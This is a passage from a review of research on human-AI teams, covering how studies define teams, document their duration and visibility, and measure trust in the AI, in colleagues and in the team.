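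Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed a wider range of research, covering 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Of these, 22% were set in general workplaces or teams, 19% in games, 12% in aviation and the military, 11% in emergency response and 9% in healthcare. The main subject was performance in 24 studies, trust in 15, explainability and transparency in 13, and autonomy, which includes delegating to the AI and overriding it, in 8. Kargarnovin and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality because the studies' methods differed too much.

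How long teams lasted is the least documented feature of the studies. Hughes and Habli wanted to record it, but some papers did not specify it. They instead recorded whether the task would be a single event or part of a lasting arrangement in real life, so readers cannot tell from this measure how many rounds participants played. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* that studies often cover isolated phases of a team's development.

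Kargarnovin and colleagues collected only a few findings about longer experience. In simulated rescues, people tended to use a robot's autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it. But Kelly and colleagues found that people overestimated their AI teammates and did not fully learn their strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated exposure and feedback. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people had learned where the old version failed, an effect that an experiment with one unchanging agent cannot detect. For example, if a firefighter knows that her robot misreads dusty rooms, and an update fixes this problem but causes errors in dark rooms, she may miss the new errors even if the robot makes fewer overall.

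### What 86 papers meant by a team

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether papers on human-AI teams contain the kind of evidence that their titles and abstracts suggest. The researchers began with 419 records and chose 86 papers to read in full. They selected these deliberately rather than at random, to cover a variety of settings in which reviewers might compare unlike studies.

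Three coders recorded who worked with the AI, who could overrule it, who could see its output and what was at stake. They had to note where in the paper they found the evidence. They also classified each paper by how a review could use it. A "core" paper reported direct evidence about people working with AI in an identifiable arrangement. Other papers could be used only to help explain a mechanism or provide background.

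Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 papers looked like core evidence and 12 looked borderline. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer counted as core and 4 of the 12 did, which left 42 core papers. Of all 86 papers, 27 were about one person with one AI and 23 were about several people working as peers with an AI. Terms such as "teamwork" and "coordination" did not reliably separate these two groups, since they appeared among the reported outcomes or claims in 14 of the 27 papers on pairs and 20 of the 23 on larger teams. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This omission is especially a problem for research on transparency, because a display that only one team member sees cannot give the whole team common ground.

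These counts describe the chosen papers and do not estimate how common each problem is in the field. The classification also required a lot of judgement. When pairs of coders independently classified who worked with the AI, one pair agreed on 9 of 16 papers and the other on 7 of 15. A lead researcher then settled the final labels. Another team might have moved more or fewer than 36 papers.

Shi and colleagues also had two language models classify the papers from titles, abstracts and similar information, in four runs. All four runs agreed on the type of team in 59 papers, but 20 of these shared answers differed from the final labels. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The same concern applies to *AutoAnalysis*, which checked its AI agents partly by having a model from another company repeat samples of their work. But those agents read the full papers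 before including them, and the researchers also checked small samples themselves.

### Trust in the AI, in colleagues and in the team

In one of the two audited hospital papers, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Suppose researchers added explanations to both systems and measured "trust" on a five-point scale. Suppose also that the endoscopists' trust in the AI rose from 3 to 4, while the intensive-care staff's trust in one another fell from 4 to 3 because the explanations revealed colleagues' mistakes to everyone. A reviewer who filed both results under "team trust" and averaged the two changes would conclude that explanations make no difference, even though they affected trust in both studies.

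Trust in the mixed team is different from trust in each of its members. A nurse may trust the AI's warnings and the doctor's skill but still expect the team to fail because the doctor ignores the warnings. Shi and colleagues add trust in the organisation that uses the system. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of an app in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprint. Users trusted the app largely because researchers rather than a company had made it, and detailed explanations of the calculations had little effect on their experience or their intention to use it. Researchers who measure trust in the app with a questionnaire could easily mistake users' confidence in its makers for confidence in its calculations.

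These kinds of trust are sometimes linked, but they do not always rise and fall together, so confusing them can be misleading. A National Academies presentation cites a 2021 study by McNeese and colleagues in which people who trusted an AI teammate less also trusted their human teammates less. But in the crime-mapping experiment by Eloy and colleagues, students lost trust in an unreliable agent without a significant drop in their trust in each other.

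Tielman and colleagues distinguish people, agents and whole teams, each of which can trust or be trusted, giving nine combinations. They note that most studies with both people and AI examine only people's trust in the AI, and they include in this group a 2025 review of trust in autonomous teammates by Duan and colleagues. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, Duan and colleagues sort the influences on trust and emphasise properties of the agent, such as its transparency and reliability. The same influences may not affect trust between the people in the team.

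### How rarely studies combine control, explanation and time

These reviews do not give the number of studies that would be most useful for understanding how control and explanation affect trust over time. The closest available figures are rough substitutes.

| Type of study | Closest available count | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Measures trust repeatedly | None | The reviews record whether a study concerned trust, but not how often it measured it |
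| Lets people direct the AI | People managed others in 20 of Hughes and Habli's 54 studies | "Managing" includes supervising an AI without being able to redirect it |
| Varies control and explanation together | None of the 104 studies in Kargarnovin and colleagues' summary has both autonomy and explainability or transparency among its listed subjects | The list gives each study's subjects, not everything that its experimenters varied |

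Although the last row shows zero, Bohlen and colleagues and Hauptman and colleagues have each run experiments that varied both control and explanation. Neither group followed trust through a series of errors. In the kitchen game by Paleja and colleagues, everyone who could rewrite the teammate's rules could also see them, so that experiment can show what control adds to explanation, but not the effect of control alone.
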